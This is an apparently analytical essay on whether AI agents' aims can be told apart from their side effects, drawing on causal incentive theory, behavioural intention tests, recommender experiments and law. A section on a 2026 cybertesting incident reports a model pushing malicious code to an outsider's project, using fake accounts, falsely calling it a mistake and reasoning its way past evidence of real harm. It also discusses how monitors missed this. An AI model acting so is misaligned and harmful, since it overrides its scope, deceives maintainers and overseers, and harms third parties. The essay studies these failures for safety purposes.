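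A path only makes an incentive possible, but the definition counts any difference in expected utility, however small. Most of the effects of disturbed air cancel out in a forecast, so the expected gain from influencing the traffic in Lima might be a billionth of a point, but it would be exactly zero only by coincidence. The criterion then fails as the count of changed variables did, because it gives the same answer for everything and can't help a designer decide what to worry about.

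Path-specific objectives are less vulnerable. When designers impute the weather, the agent loses whatever it could have gained through the weather, whether that was four points or a billionth of a point. But the designers can no longer use the graph to decide which parts of the world to impute. They can't impute everything, because then no action could make the building cooler in the agent's calculations.

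Scoring the agent over a shorter period would also help. If its score depends only on today's costs, next month's storms come too late to affect it, so no path to the score runs through them.

### Large gains and small ones

In practice, people who draw causal graphs leave out arrows they consider negligible. This is sensible, but it means they have judged the size of effects before they apply a criterion that ignores size.

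The obvious remedy is to count an incentive only if the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold would have to be relative to something, because multiplying every utility by 1,000 makes every gain 1,000 times larger without changing the agent's choices. Whether an incentive counts would also depend on how finely we divide the world. The strikes on the factories were worth 4 points in total. If there are 1,000 factories, each with its own variable, and the gains add up, each strike is worth 0.004. With a threshold of 0.01, the incentive for the attack as a whole would count, but the incentive for each individual strike would not.

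The test for intention has a natural threshold, because a gain matters only if it is large enough to affect the choice. An agent that prefers cooling to idling by 9 points won't choose differently because of a billionth of a point. But small gains can decide between options that are otherwise equal. Suppose two fan schedules cool the building equally well at the same cost, and one also nudges the weather, which is worth 0.001 points to the agent. The agent picks that schedule. It intends only to cool the building if its choice is compared with idling, but it intends to nudge the weather if its choice is compared with the other schedule. The second description seems better. An agent that makes millions of such choices might influence the world a good deal without giving up anything it wanted.

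Coarser variables would remove many of the tiny paths. A designer who describes the weather by its yearly totals, which the fans barely affect, can reasonably leave out the arrow. But those totals wouldn't reveal an agent that redirected storms toward factories. To detect that, the designer has to think in advance to include a variable for storms that hit factories.

Using the variables that the agent plans with would be less arbitrary. This is the idea behind the suggestion about people who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Using these variables would also deal with many butterfly effects, because an agent that has no idea how its fans affect traffic in Lima can't plan to use them to change that traffic.

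Unfortunately, it favours clever agents. Bennett noted that someone can separate two effects in thought without believing that one could ever occur without the other. If the bomber has once imagined that the children lie as if dead and then get up, he has the concepts he needs for his excuse. A more capable agent would presumably make more of these distinctions and so intend fewer harms, even if it did exactly the same things.

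### Who gets to describe the plan

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that the agent's preferred description of an act has no special authority. Fitzpatrick quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that the facts about your chosen means "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit". *What have I done?* argues that what we intend depends on the ordinary, shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action, and that no theory of closeness gives a better criterion. On this view, the cavers intend to kill the man even if they are thinking about something else, because everyone understands that blowing a man to pieces is killing him.

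This works well for dynamite, which people have long understood. It would be less helpful for an agent that does something new, such as adjusting millions of fan schedules, because people have no shared understanding of what counts as doing that. Fitzpatrick also says that a good account can leave some grey areas, as long as it settles a wide range of important cases. That standard is reasonable for people, who rarely search for the grey areas, but training can reward a machine for finding them.

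*Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Hills 2007) defends the traditional distinction using Bratman's account, on which an intention guides further planning. This account may not condemn the cavers. If the man landed outside alive, they would climb out past him without trying to kill him, so by Bratman's test they probably didn't intend his death. But the test also shows that they would look for more dynamite if he were still stuck after the first explosion.

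These predictions stay the same however we draw the graph. A designer who knew from them that the cavers were prepared to keep blowing the man up until the exit was clear could write the rule against that, without settling whether they intended to kill him.

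## Can aims be detected in real systems?

A designer can forbid an agent to keep blowing up a man trapped in an exit until the exit is clear, but someone then has to find out whether the agent would do it. If the agent is a trained network, an observer has to infer from its actions, the text it writes, and its weights and activations whether it is steering some part of the world toward an outcome or only affecting it as a side effect.

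### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching

Ward and colleagues have a version of their test for intention that uses only behaviour. Observers record what the agent does, then arrange for some outcome to happen whatever the agent does, and let it choose again. If the agent changes course, it *behaviourally intended* that outcome.

They describe the agent by a rule $\Gamma$, which gives the policy it would adopt in any version of its environment. Let $M$ be the actual environment and $\pi = \Gamma(M)$ the agent's actual policy. Let $M_{Y_\pi \mid W}$ be an altered environment in which the outcomes in the set $Y$ keep the values that $\pi$ would have given them, in the settings $W$. The agent behaviourally intends the outcomes in $Y$ if

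$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_{Y_\pi \mid W})$$

and neither $Y$ nor $W$ includes anything unnecessary. No utilities appear in this definition.

Suppose one agent directs storms at factories and another causes storms by accident with its fans. If observers could guarantee that storms would strike the factories, only the first agent would change its behavior. The observers could therefore tell the two apart without knowing what either values.

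Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their original definition under two conditions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, which means that it adopts a best policy however anyone alters its environment. It must also prefer its actual policy to the alternative only when that policy scores strictly higher. This second condition prevents errors when policies tie. Suppose an agent heats a greenhouse only to keep a plant alive, and heating carries no penalty. If the plant were certain to survive, heating and not heating would be equally good. An agent that kept heating would then look as if it had never been trying to save the plant.

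Robust optimality is much harder to satisfy. The proof uses it to show that an agent won't switch policies when we guarantee an outcome it didn't intend. Its old policy would still score higher than the new one, so switching would be a mistake, and a robustly optimal agent makes no mistakes. But a real agent might switch because the altered situation confuses it, and the test would count its confusion as an intention. The test also applies to very simple systems. A thermostat stops heating when the room is going to be warm anyway, so by this test it intends to warm the room.

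### A coin, a banana and a translation

Ward and colleagues illustrated the test with systems that are now several generations old. One was an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent would have scored the same whether it learned to seek the coin or the right-hand end.

When researchers put the coin in front of this agent, it ran on to the end of the level. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped going to the end when a coin was put in front of it. By the test, only the second agent had intended to get the coin. Strictly, the test also requires guaranteeing the coin together with other outcomes, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible in practice. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would also have run on, so the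 first agent's result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it approved, but if the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It worked toward "monkey" first and then "banana", so the test can reveal means as well as ends.

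GPT-4 had no assigned goal in the next example. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 replied that they should call an ambulance and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

The result was ambiguous when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user already had the knowledge.

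Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle in the road. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they think it may have been intentionally instructing the user after all.

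The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and drew attention to the explosive, so either could explain why GPT-4 refused. A further comparison could separate these effects by having the user name the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee would not explain the refusal.

All of this evidence comes from a few example conversations, and language models can react to small changes in wording. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts to enough kinds of task to be approximately robustly optimal, but they conclude that it is unclear how far this assumption holds for language models. The observer's causal model also has to match the agent's, which is reasonable to assume for a game about bananas but less so for an agent that knows more about the weather than its observers.

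### How strongly a system aims

When an agent steers toward an outcome only some of the time, a score may be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a score based on how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Suppose the system has to choose one of $n$ options, and let $U$ be the utility function for the goal we have in mind. Let $\pi_\beta$ be an imaginary policy that picks option $a$ in situation $s$ with a probability proportional to

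$$e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid s,a]}.$$

If $\beta$ is zero, this policy picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, it picks the best option more and more reliably. The score is

$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

where the average is over the choices the system really makes. MacDermott and colleagues call it *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, because $\pi_\beta$ is the most random policy that achieves a given level of utility. In a small grid world, they found that the score fell as they made an agent act at random more often.

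Suppose the factories move among four coasts, and each day an agent picks one of four fan schedules, each sending storms to a different coast. If the agent always hits the factories, assuming that it wants to hit them lets us predict every choice, and it scores $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits per day. If it picks schedules for reasons unconnected with the factories, it hits them a quarter of the time, and the assumption doesn't help us predict its choices, so it scores zero. An agent that hits them 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other three coasts scores about 0.64 bits.

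This works because the factories move independently of everything else the agent might want. As with the intention quotient, an observer can't use the score to distinguish an aim from a side effect that always accompanies it, such as the dead fish in the river. The observer has to find or create situations in which one occurs without the other, as the researchers did when they moved the coin.

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines optimization in terms of physical systems rather than choices. An optimizing system is one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, even if something pushes it off course along the way. A ball in a bowl qualifies, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Few people would say that the ball intends to be there, so the definition is broader than intention, but it suggests a useful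 experiment, which is to push a system off course and see whether it still moves toward the same states.

Suppose we could push one of the storms off course. If an agent is directing the storms, it adjusts its fans to send that storm back toward the factories, or sends another. If the storms are accidental, nothing brings the one we pushed back. This test is close to Bratman's idea that someone who intends an outcome keeps track of it, except that we look for the correction in the whole system and don't need to know which part is the agent.

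### One push on a Monday

An agent that wanted a storm to strike a port next year would have to keep adjusting the weather, which would give observers many chances to notice. But if the target date were only a few days away, the agent might need to intervene only once.

Suppose an agent with an excellent forecast picks a fan schedule on Monday because it will bring a storm to an industrial port on Sunday, and then does nothing more about the weather. Another agent picks the same schedule because electricity is cheap at those hours. The two leave the same records and cause the same storm, and neither would respond if we pushed the storm off course on Wednesday. Real fans are far too weak for this, but the example shows what the tests require.

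The goal-directedness score doesn't help with a single choice. If observers may try any goal, they can always find one that predicts the choice perfectly, namely wanting whatever happened. If they fix the goal in advance, they need to know how likely each schedule was to bring a storm to the port. Observers who can't forecast as well as the agent will think all the schedules equally likely to do so, and will therefore calculate a score of zero for both agents.

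The agents differ in what they would have done on Monday if the factories had been somewhere else. Because an agent is software, its designers can test this by copying it and running the decision again with an altered map. They don't have to simulate the atmosphere to see whether the copy picks a different schedule. They should also try irrelevant changes, such as moving a few farms, because some agents will pick a different schedule after almost any change to their input.

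If the schedule depends on the factories in particular, the agent is probably taking them into account, but it might be trying to avoid them. To find out, observers have to know where each schedule would have sent the storm, which requires forecasts as good as the agent's. So when the agent knows much more about the weather than the observers do, they may be able to show that it is taking the factories into account but not whether it is steering the storm toward or away from them.

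### The attack on a stranger's software

In 2026, after a serious incident, researchers reran an agent's decisions with altered information. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had been testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers had deliberately left the models connected to the internet, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. The AI company Anthropic reviewed the behaviour of its model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

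In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model first tried permitted methods, then concluded that its target obtained software from public projects and looked for one to corrupt. When a reviewer noticed the malicious code, the model called this an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to put the code back. We would expect this behavior if getting the code accepted was part of its plan, so deceiving the project's maintainer was a means rather than a by-product.

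Any damage to that person, or to others who installed the software, looks more like a by-product, because it wouldn't have helped the model retrieve the data. This fits Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which attributes the incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. If that is right, a rule against aiming to harm people might not have covered the attack, but a rule against trying to change outsiders' software would have. The model also used the maintainer in the way Quinn's version of the doctrine condemns.

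A researcher could check this with Ward and colleagues' test by telling the model that its code was already running on the target and seeing whether it left the maintainer alone. The researcher would also tell the model that the project was about to be ruined anyway and see whether the model still attacked.

UK AISI designed its replays to answer a different question. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from a summary of the model's work up to the moment before it submitted the code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

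With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the permitted scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results suggest that harm to the maintainer had very little weight in the model's choice. They don't show that the model was aiming at the harm, since it would have carried on whether it wanted to hurt somebody or just didn't care. A model that aimed at harming real people might attack more often once it learned that the maintainer was real, but Mythos 5 was already attacking so consistently that its attack rate could hardly rise. Its position resembles that of Ashton's man with the bomb on the plane, who has no wish to kill the passengers but cares too little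 about them to go shopping instead.

Another limitation is that the replays begin partway through a task, so the model may just be continuing the harmful behaviour already in its record. Anthropic noted this problem in September 2026 when it ran similar experiments on other incidents. A replay from the start of the task would better test whether the model would choose the attack at all.

### Did the model foresee the harm?

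Calling the harm a foreseen side effect assumes that the model expected it. In August, Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the testers were not yet sure when the agent had understood it was acting in the real world. Mythos 5 had often written that the maintainer was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of bad argument for that conclusion in models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file for an AI coding assistant in the project that the maintainer was an AI planted by the testers, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers found no clearly bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

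If so, an agent can have the knowledge it needs to foresee a harm and still fail to use it when it acts. This resembles the case of an agent that avoids testing its waste for poison, except that Mythos 5 had already collected the evidence. A rule that depends on what the agent expects would excuse the agent for reasoning badly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame avoids this because it can use the probabilities the agent should have had.

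Other models also attacked after stating that the attack would do harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found this in six of the seven models they compared, but when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three.

They also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the scope of the task, whereas Mythos 5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles. Counting attacks doesn't distinguish these two kinds of restraint, even though the second would probably disappear if the obstacles were removed.

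Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attempted delivery. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may partly explain the improvement in its newer models, while UK AISI can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised a test. Any behavioural test of aims has this problem, because the observer guarantees an outcome or alters a map, and the test works only if the agent takes the change at face value. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

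### Judges who disapprove of the result

People who examine an incident like this already know that it was bad, and that can affect what they think the agent intended. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a programme to increase profits and says he doesn't care about the environment at all. Half of them read that the chairman had been told the programme would also harm the environment, and the other half read that he had been told it would help.

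Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. Yet his aim is the same in both stories. He would still start the programme if the same harm or help were going to happen whatever he did, so by the test of Ward and colleagues he intended neither effect.

This needn't mean that people are confused, since they may use "intentionally" to include harms that someone knowingly accepts, as the law does with oblique intent. But suppose one data centre's fans send a storm into a town and another's bring rain to farmers in a drought. If reviewers have to decide whether each data centre's agent meant to change the weather, they may be more suspicious of the first agent even when the evidence is the same. It would be safer to ask them what each agent would have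 done if the storm or the rain had been coming anyway.

UK AISI and Anthropic both relied on language models to classify much of what they found. Those models learned from human writing, so it would be worth checking whether they classify it the same way people do.

### Looking inside the agent

Behavioural tests have trouble with single decisions and with agents that recognise they are being tested. Daniel Filan, who wrote the data-centre example, said he was probably most excited about looking inside the system with transparency tools, to find out when it is deliberately optimising for a part of the world that people don't want it to care about, such as who will be alive in the distant future. He also saw a major drawback, which is that the method might require several philosophical advances in understanding how a thought refers to something, and a better account of what optimisation is.

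The problem of reference arises as soon as researchers try to interpret what they find. Suppose a pattern of activity appears in the data-centre agent's network whenever the agent considers pictures of factories. The pattern might stand for factories, for large flat roofs or for places that use a lot of electricity. These usually go together, so ordinary data won't show which is right, and it isn't obvious what would. If the designers have forbidden the agent to influence factories, they need to know whether the pattern stands for factories or for something else.

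Even if a pattern inside the agent certainly represented factories, it wouldn't show that the agent was aiming storms at them, since an agent trying to keep storms away from factories would need the pattern too. Researchers would have to change the pattern and see how the agent's choice of fan schedule changed. This is like the altered map test, except that the change is made inside the agent, so the agent doesn't have to believe anything a tester tells it.

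Current tools give weaker evidence than that. Anthropic used two of them on another incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library during a test that was accidentally connected to the internet. One tool describes a model's internal activity in a paragraph of ordinary language, but the description can include invented details. The other gives only a score for each word, based on how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes that word. Together they weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted.

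Anthropic also used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to conclude that when Mythos 5 takes reckless actions for a user, it is aware that they are transgressive. This is useful evidence about what a model knows, but it reveals less about its aims, because an agent can know that it is breaking a rule even if breaking the rule is not part of its plan.

The text that models write while they work is easier to interpret. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that Claude's statements alone did not justify such strong claims about its beliefs. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result from the incident on its own judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs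 after only 1 per cent of its actions. When told that its answer would be private, it acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent.

In these incidents, the model's written reasoning seems to have shown its plans more reliably than its beliefs about the maintainer or the internet. For instance, Mythos 5 wrote openly about how to disguise malicious code. This makes sense if a model uses its reasoning to organise a long task, because it has to keep track of its means but can finish the task with a false belief about who will suffer. A monitor that checks for forbidden means might therefore work better than one that checks whether the model believed it was doing harm. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the software-library incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

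Such evidence may become harder to get. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. If an agent could pick Monday's fan schedule without writing anything about factories, a monitor would have nothing to read.

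## Is influence that nobody aimed at safe enough?

Suppose observers could overcome these difficulties and establish that the data-centre agent has no aims about the weather. Its fans would still move storms, and its hot water might still kill the fish in the river. A limit on aims allows this influence, so the limit's safety depends on how much harm an agent does to things it isn't trying to affect.

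### A box that opens only under the right pressure

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots, but not when someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, because most people can think for themselves and others pull them in many directions.

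Their other comparison comes from computing. A program may make its user type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes a project. This prevents accidental deletion but not sabotage, since anyone who wants to destroy the project will type the words. A limit on aims is most useful for things like this project, which are well protected against accidents but poorly protected against deliberate attack.

Nobody has a general way to prove that something is stable, though a single example can prove that it isn't. If deliberate action can harm something, some accidental sequence of actions could harm it too. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". It must also depend on how much the agent does. If one random move in a million opens a box, a person who makes a hundred random moves will almost certainly not open it, but a machine that makes ten million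 a day will open it about ten times a day. Likewise, even if people's beliefs have survived centuries of human persuasion, they may be less stable around a system that chooses what hundreds of millions of people read.

### Preferences that drift anyway

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation has ten types of user, ten types of article, and a table of how likely each type of user is to click on each type of article. A small neural network picks articles for whoever visits and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who like their recommendations visit more often, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever they see. A population of these networks learns for 2,000 steps, and copies of the best performers replace the worst every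 ten steps.

The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, since a recommender may fairly win visits by giving good service. They scored each network as if the network had not changed anyone's preferences, and used these scores to decide which networks to copy. They tried all three ways of estimating the delicate state, and used random recommendations for the policy baseline.

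They ran the experiment with 100 different sets of random numbers. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the one based on random recommendations did slightly better. The networks remained about as accurate as before, and users' loyalty changed at about the same rate.

But preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one, even without an incentive to change anyone's preferences, because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

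The experiment shows that designers can successfully remove an incentive and still be left with much of the change they were worried about. It doesn't show how stable human preferences are, because the programmers made the simulated users drift, and real people also get bored. It also doesn't show how much of the drift would be harmful. Someone who reads about gardening every day and comes to love it may be better off.

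### Selection without an aim

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built the simulation to study the step in which copies of the best networks replace the worst. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a learning system causes in its own future data. A recommender can become more accurate by learning what its users like, or by driving away unpredictable users and making the rest more predictable. A system that learns only from its immediate results should not learn the second method, because the benefits come later.

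To test this, Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self, choosing each round to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learner to consider only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation stands for anything that alters the world now and increases reward later, such as changing a user's tastes.

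The ordinary learner did defect. The researchers then trained a population of learners and, at intervals, replaced the bottom 20 per cent with copies of the top performers. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each still learned only from its current reward. Those that happened to cooperate did well and so were copied more often.

The same thing can happen without a population. In three of five runs, an agent using Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection mostly followed defection, for −0.5. This could lead it to estimate, wrongly, that cooperating earned at least as high a reward as defecting in the current round.

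In the news simulation, copying the best networks raised accuracy sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only with networks more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weak systems may pass a safety test that stronger ones would fail.

Suppose a company runs 100 data centres, each with an agent that considers only today's cooling. Every year the company replaces its 20 least profitable agents with copies of the 20 most profitable. One agent happens to blow its hot air toward a neighbouring factory. The factory closes, electricity in the area becomes cheaper, and that data centre becomes the most profitable. After a few years, many of the company's agents may be blowing hot air at their neighbours. An agent would do the same even if the neighbouring factory were guaranteed to close anyway, so by the test of Ward and colleagues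 it doesn't intend the closure. The company may not intend it either, if its managers look only at profits.

Butterfly effects are a poor basis for this kind of selection because they don't repeat. A fan schedule that happened to bring mild weather last year will bring different weather this year, so an agent's copies won't get the same benefit. Selection can more easily act on effects that repeat, such as hot air that reaches the factory every day or posts that affect one user after another in the same way.

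### Behaving as if it had an aim

An agent's influence can look deliberate even when the agent has no incentive to exert it. Selection is one way this happens, and Armstrong and Gorman (2021) describe another in *Counterfactual control incentives*. They consider a mobile game in which an AI picks each new player's opponent and earns a reward when the player buys something. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive weapon may decide that the weapon won the fight, and buy one. To keep the AI from exploiting this, the designers score it on what the player would have bought if their opinion of the weapons had not changed.

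Suppose the AI can choose an opponent with either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that is more expensive but no better. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, but the one with the flashy sword also makes the player overrate that sword. The player would have bought the longsword if their opinion of the flashy sword had not changed, so the AI gains nothing by choosing the opponent who carries it.

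Suppose the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword, and a player who loses to it comes to overrate it but also starts to learn how to use one. The designers have protected the player's opinion but not their skill, so the AI has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned about the mace without coming to overrate it. Its data include no such player, so they fit equally well the theory that players buy the mace because they overrate it and the theory that they buy it because they know how to use it. If the AI learns the theory about skill, it keeps choosing the opponent with the mace, just as it did before the designers changed its score.

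A player's skill and opinion have *mutual information*, so knowing one helps to predict the other. Armstrong and Gorman argue that this will generally undermine the method. Searching for unusual players who could settle the question may not help much. For example, an artist might buy the mace for its looks without ever overrating it, and the AI would then treat every player based on what it had learned from the artist.

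Armstrong and Gorman criticised the recommender that Carey and colleagues had redesigned to ignore changes in users' opinions. One of Carey's group agreed that an agent with no incentive to control something may still influence it as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating that thing.

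A commenter on the same post gave an example in which the redesign works. A recommender suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves after declining one. The user clicks on each cat post half the time. They click on the first panda post 40 per cent of the time, but if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click on all the others. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get slightly less than one, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. The redesigned one calculates as if the user would click on each panda post 40 per cent of the time, which gives about 0.7 clicks, so it shows cats.

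The result changes if the user clicks on the first panda post 60 per cent of the time. The redesigned recommender then predicts about 1.4 clicks from pandas even if the user's opinion never changes, so it shows pandas, and the user becomes as fond of them as if the recommender had aimed for that. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more serious case in which the posts that most interest a user also happen to be the ones that would radicalise them.

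Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines the impact incentive, which covers such cases. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance from where some baseline policy would have left it. The redesigned recommender that shows pandas has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, but it can have an impact incentive on them.

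On a graph, an impact incentive is possible whenever the agent's decision can affect both the variable and the utility, even by separate paths. Because of butterfly effects, almost every variable meets this condition, so designers have to look at the direction and size of the effects. Unintended influence is fairly safe when what makes an action useful to the agent is unrelated to what makes it harmful. When the two go together, as when interesting posts radicalise people or a river is the cheapest place to dump hot water, the agent will repeatedly do harm without intending to.

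### A storm worth a tenth of a point

In the hurricane example, the agent gets 10 points for a cool building and loses 1 for running the fans, so normal cooling scores 9. Suppose another fan schedule loses only 0.9, but the agent forecasts that this schedule will send a storm onto a town. The designers have done their best to prevent this by treating the weather as delicate and subtracting 1,000 points if people in the town die.

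An ordinary agent with that score would choose the normal schedule. But the path-specific agent has to calculate as if the weather were the same as when the agent was idle. In that weather no storm reaches the town and nobody dies, so the agent doesn't count the 1,000 points. The cheap schedule scores 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 and the normal one scores 9, so the agent picks the cheap schedule, which destroys the town.

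The agent didn't intend to harm anyone. It would have chosen the same schedule if the storm had been certain to hit the town anyway, and it would have accepted an equally cheap schedule that sent the storm out to sea. But its builders made it ignore the deaths by stopping it from using the weather.

How often this happens depends on whether cheaper schedules are more likely to be deadly. If one schedule in a thousand sends a storm onto the town, regardless of cost, the agent will pick such a schedule about once in a thousand days. An agent that wanted to hit the town would do so whenever it could. The fans also prevent about as many storms as they cause.

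That is a good defence of an agent that can't forecast storms, but a poor defence of one that can. Before the agent looks at the forecast, running its fans leaves the town's risk unchanged. Once it has seen that a storm will hit the town under the cheap schedule but not under the normal one, choosing the cheap schedule turns a small risk into a near certainty. As its forecasts improve, the agent could prevent more harm at almost no cost, but a limit only on its aims gives it no reason to prevent that harm.

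### One breakfast and ten thousand breakfasts

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that if Charlie's breakfast decides Charlie's vote, and that vote decides an election, the breakfast should not count as a high impact, because many small things could swing an election that close. This seems right if the AI doesn't know how breakfast affects the vote. If it does know, the fact that something else might have swung the election is less of an excuse.

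Filan also considers a variant, suggested by Armstrong, in which only this AI can cook a "mega-breakfast", better than any other breakfast. Charlie will vote for Norman after a normal breakfast and for Meg after the mega-breakfast. Filan instinctively thinks the AI should probably make the normal breakfast, and he takes this as some reason to serve the apricots in the original case, since Charlie would have eaten those without the AI. If so, the AI has to serve a worse breakfast to avoid changing Charlie's vote, which is also a kind of steering.

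Filan's worry about an AI that settles many close calls is most serious if its choices all lean the same way. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for 10,000 voters, and each breakfast is as likely to help one candidate as the other. The AI changes many votes, but most of the changes cancel out, and each candidate's total will typically be within about 100 votes of 5,000. Suppose instead that biscuits make each person 2 percentage points more likely to vote for Bob, and the AI serves everyone biscuits because people like them. Bob's expected total rises by 200 votes. With a million voters, the random changes would typically shift his total by no more than about 1,000 votes, but biscuits would raise his expected total by 20,000.

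One cook's taste for biscuits would hardly matter, because other cooks have other tastes. But an AI model that serves millions of people may have the same habit everywhere. No single breakfast would look suspicious, so the model's makers can find out whether the habit favours Bob only by looking at all the breakfasts together.

### What the law does with foreseen harm

Criminal law doesn't let people escape blame for serious harm merely because they weren't aiming at it. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which many American states have drawn on, separates purpose from knowledge. Someone acts with purpose if they consciously aim at a result, and with knowledge if they are aware that the result is practically certain. Under the Code, killing a person with either purpose or knowledge is murder. Other offences, such as most attempts, generally require purpose.

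English law reaches a similar result through oblique intent. In the leading case, *R v Woollin* (1998), the defendant lost his temper and killed his three-month-old son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The prosecution didn't argue that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this was too broad and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. When a defendant wasn't aiming at death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain to result from his actions and he realised this.

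A person who chose the cheap fan schedule, knowing that it was virtually certain to kill people in the town, could therefore be guilty of murder. If the forecast gave the storm only a 60 per cent chance of hitting the town, deaths would not be virtually certain, but the person could still be reckless, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. The law thus has several categories for harm that nobody aimed at and doesn't excuse all of it.

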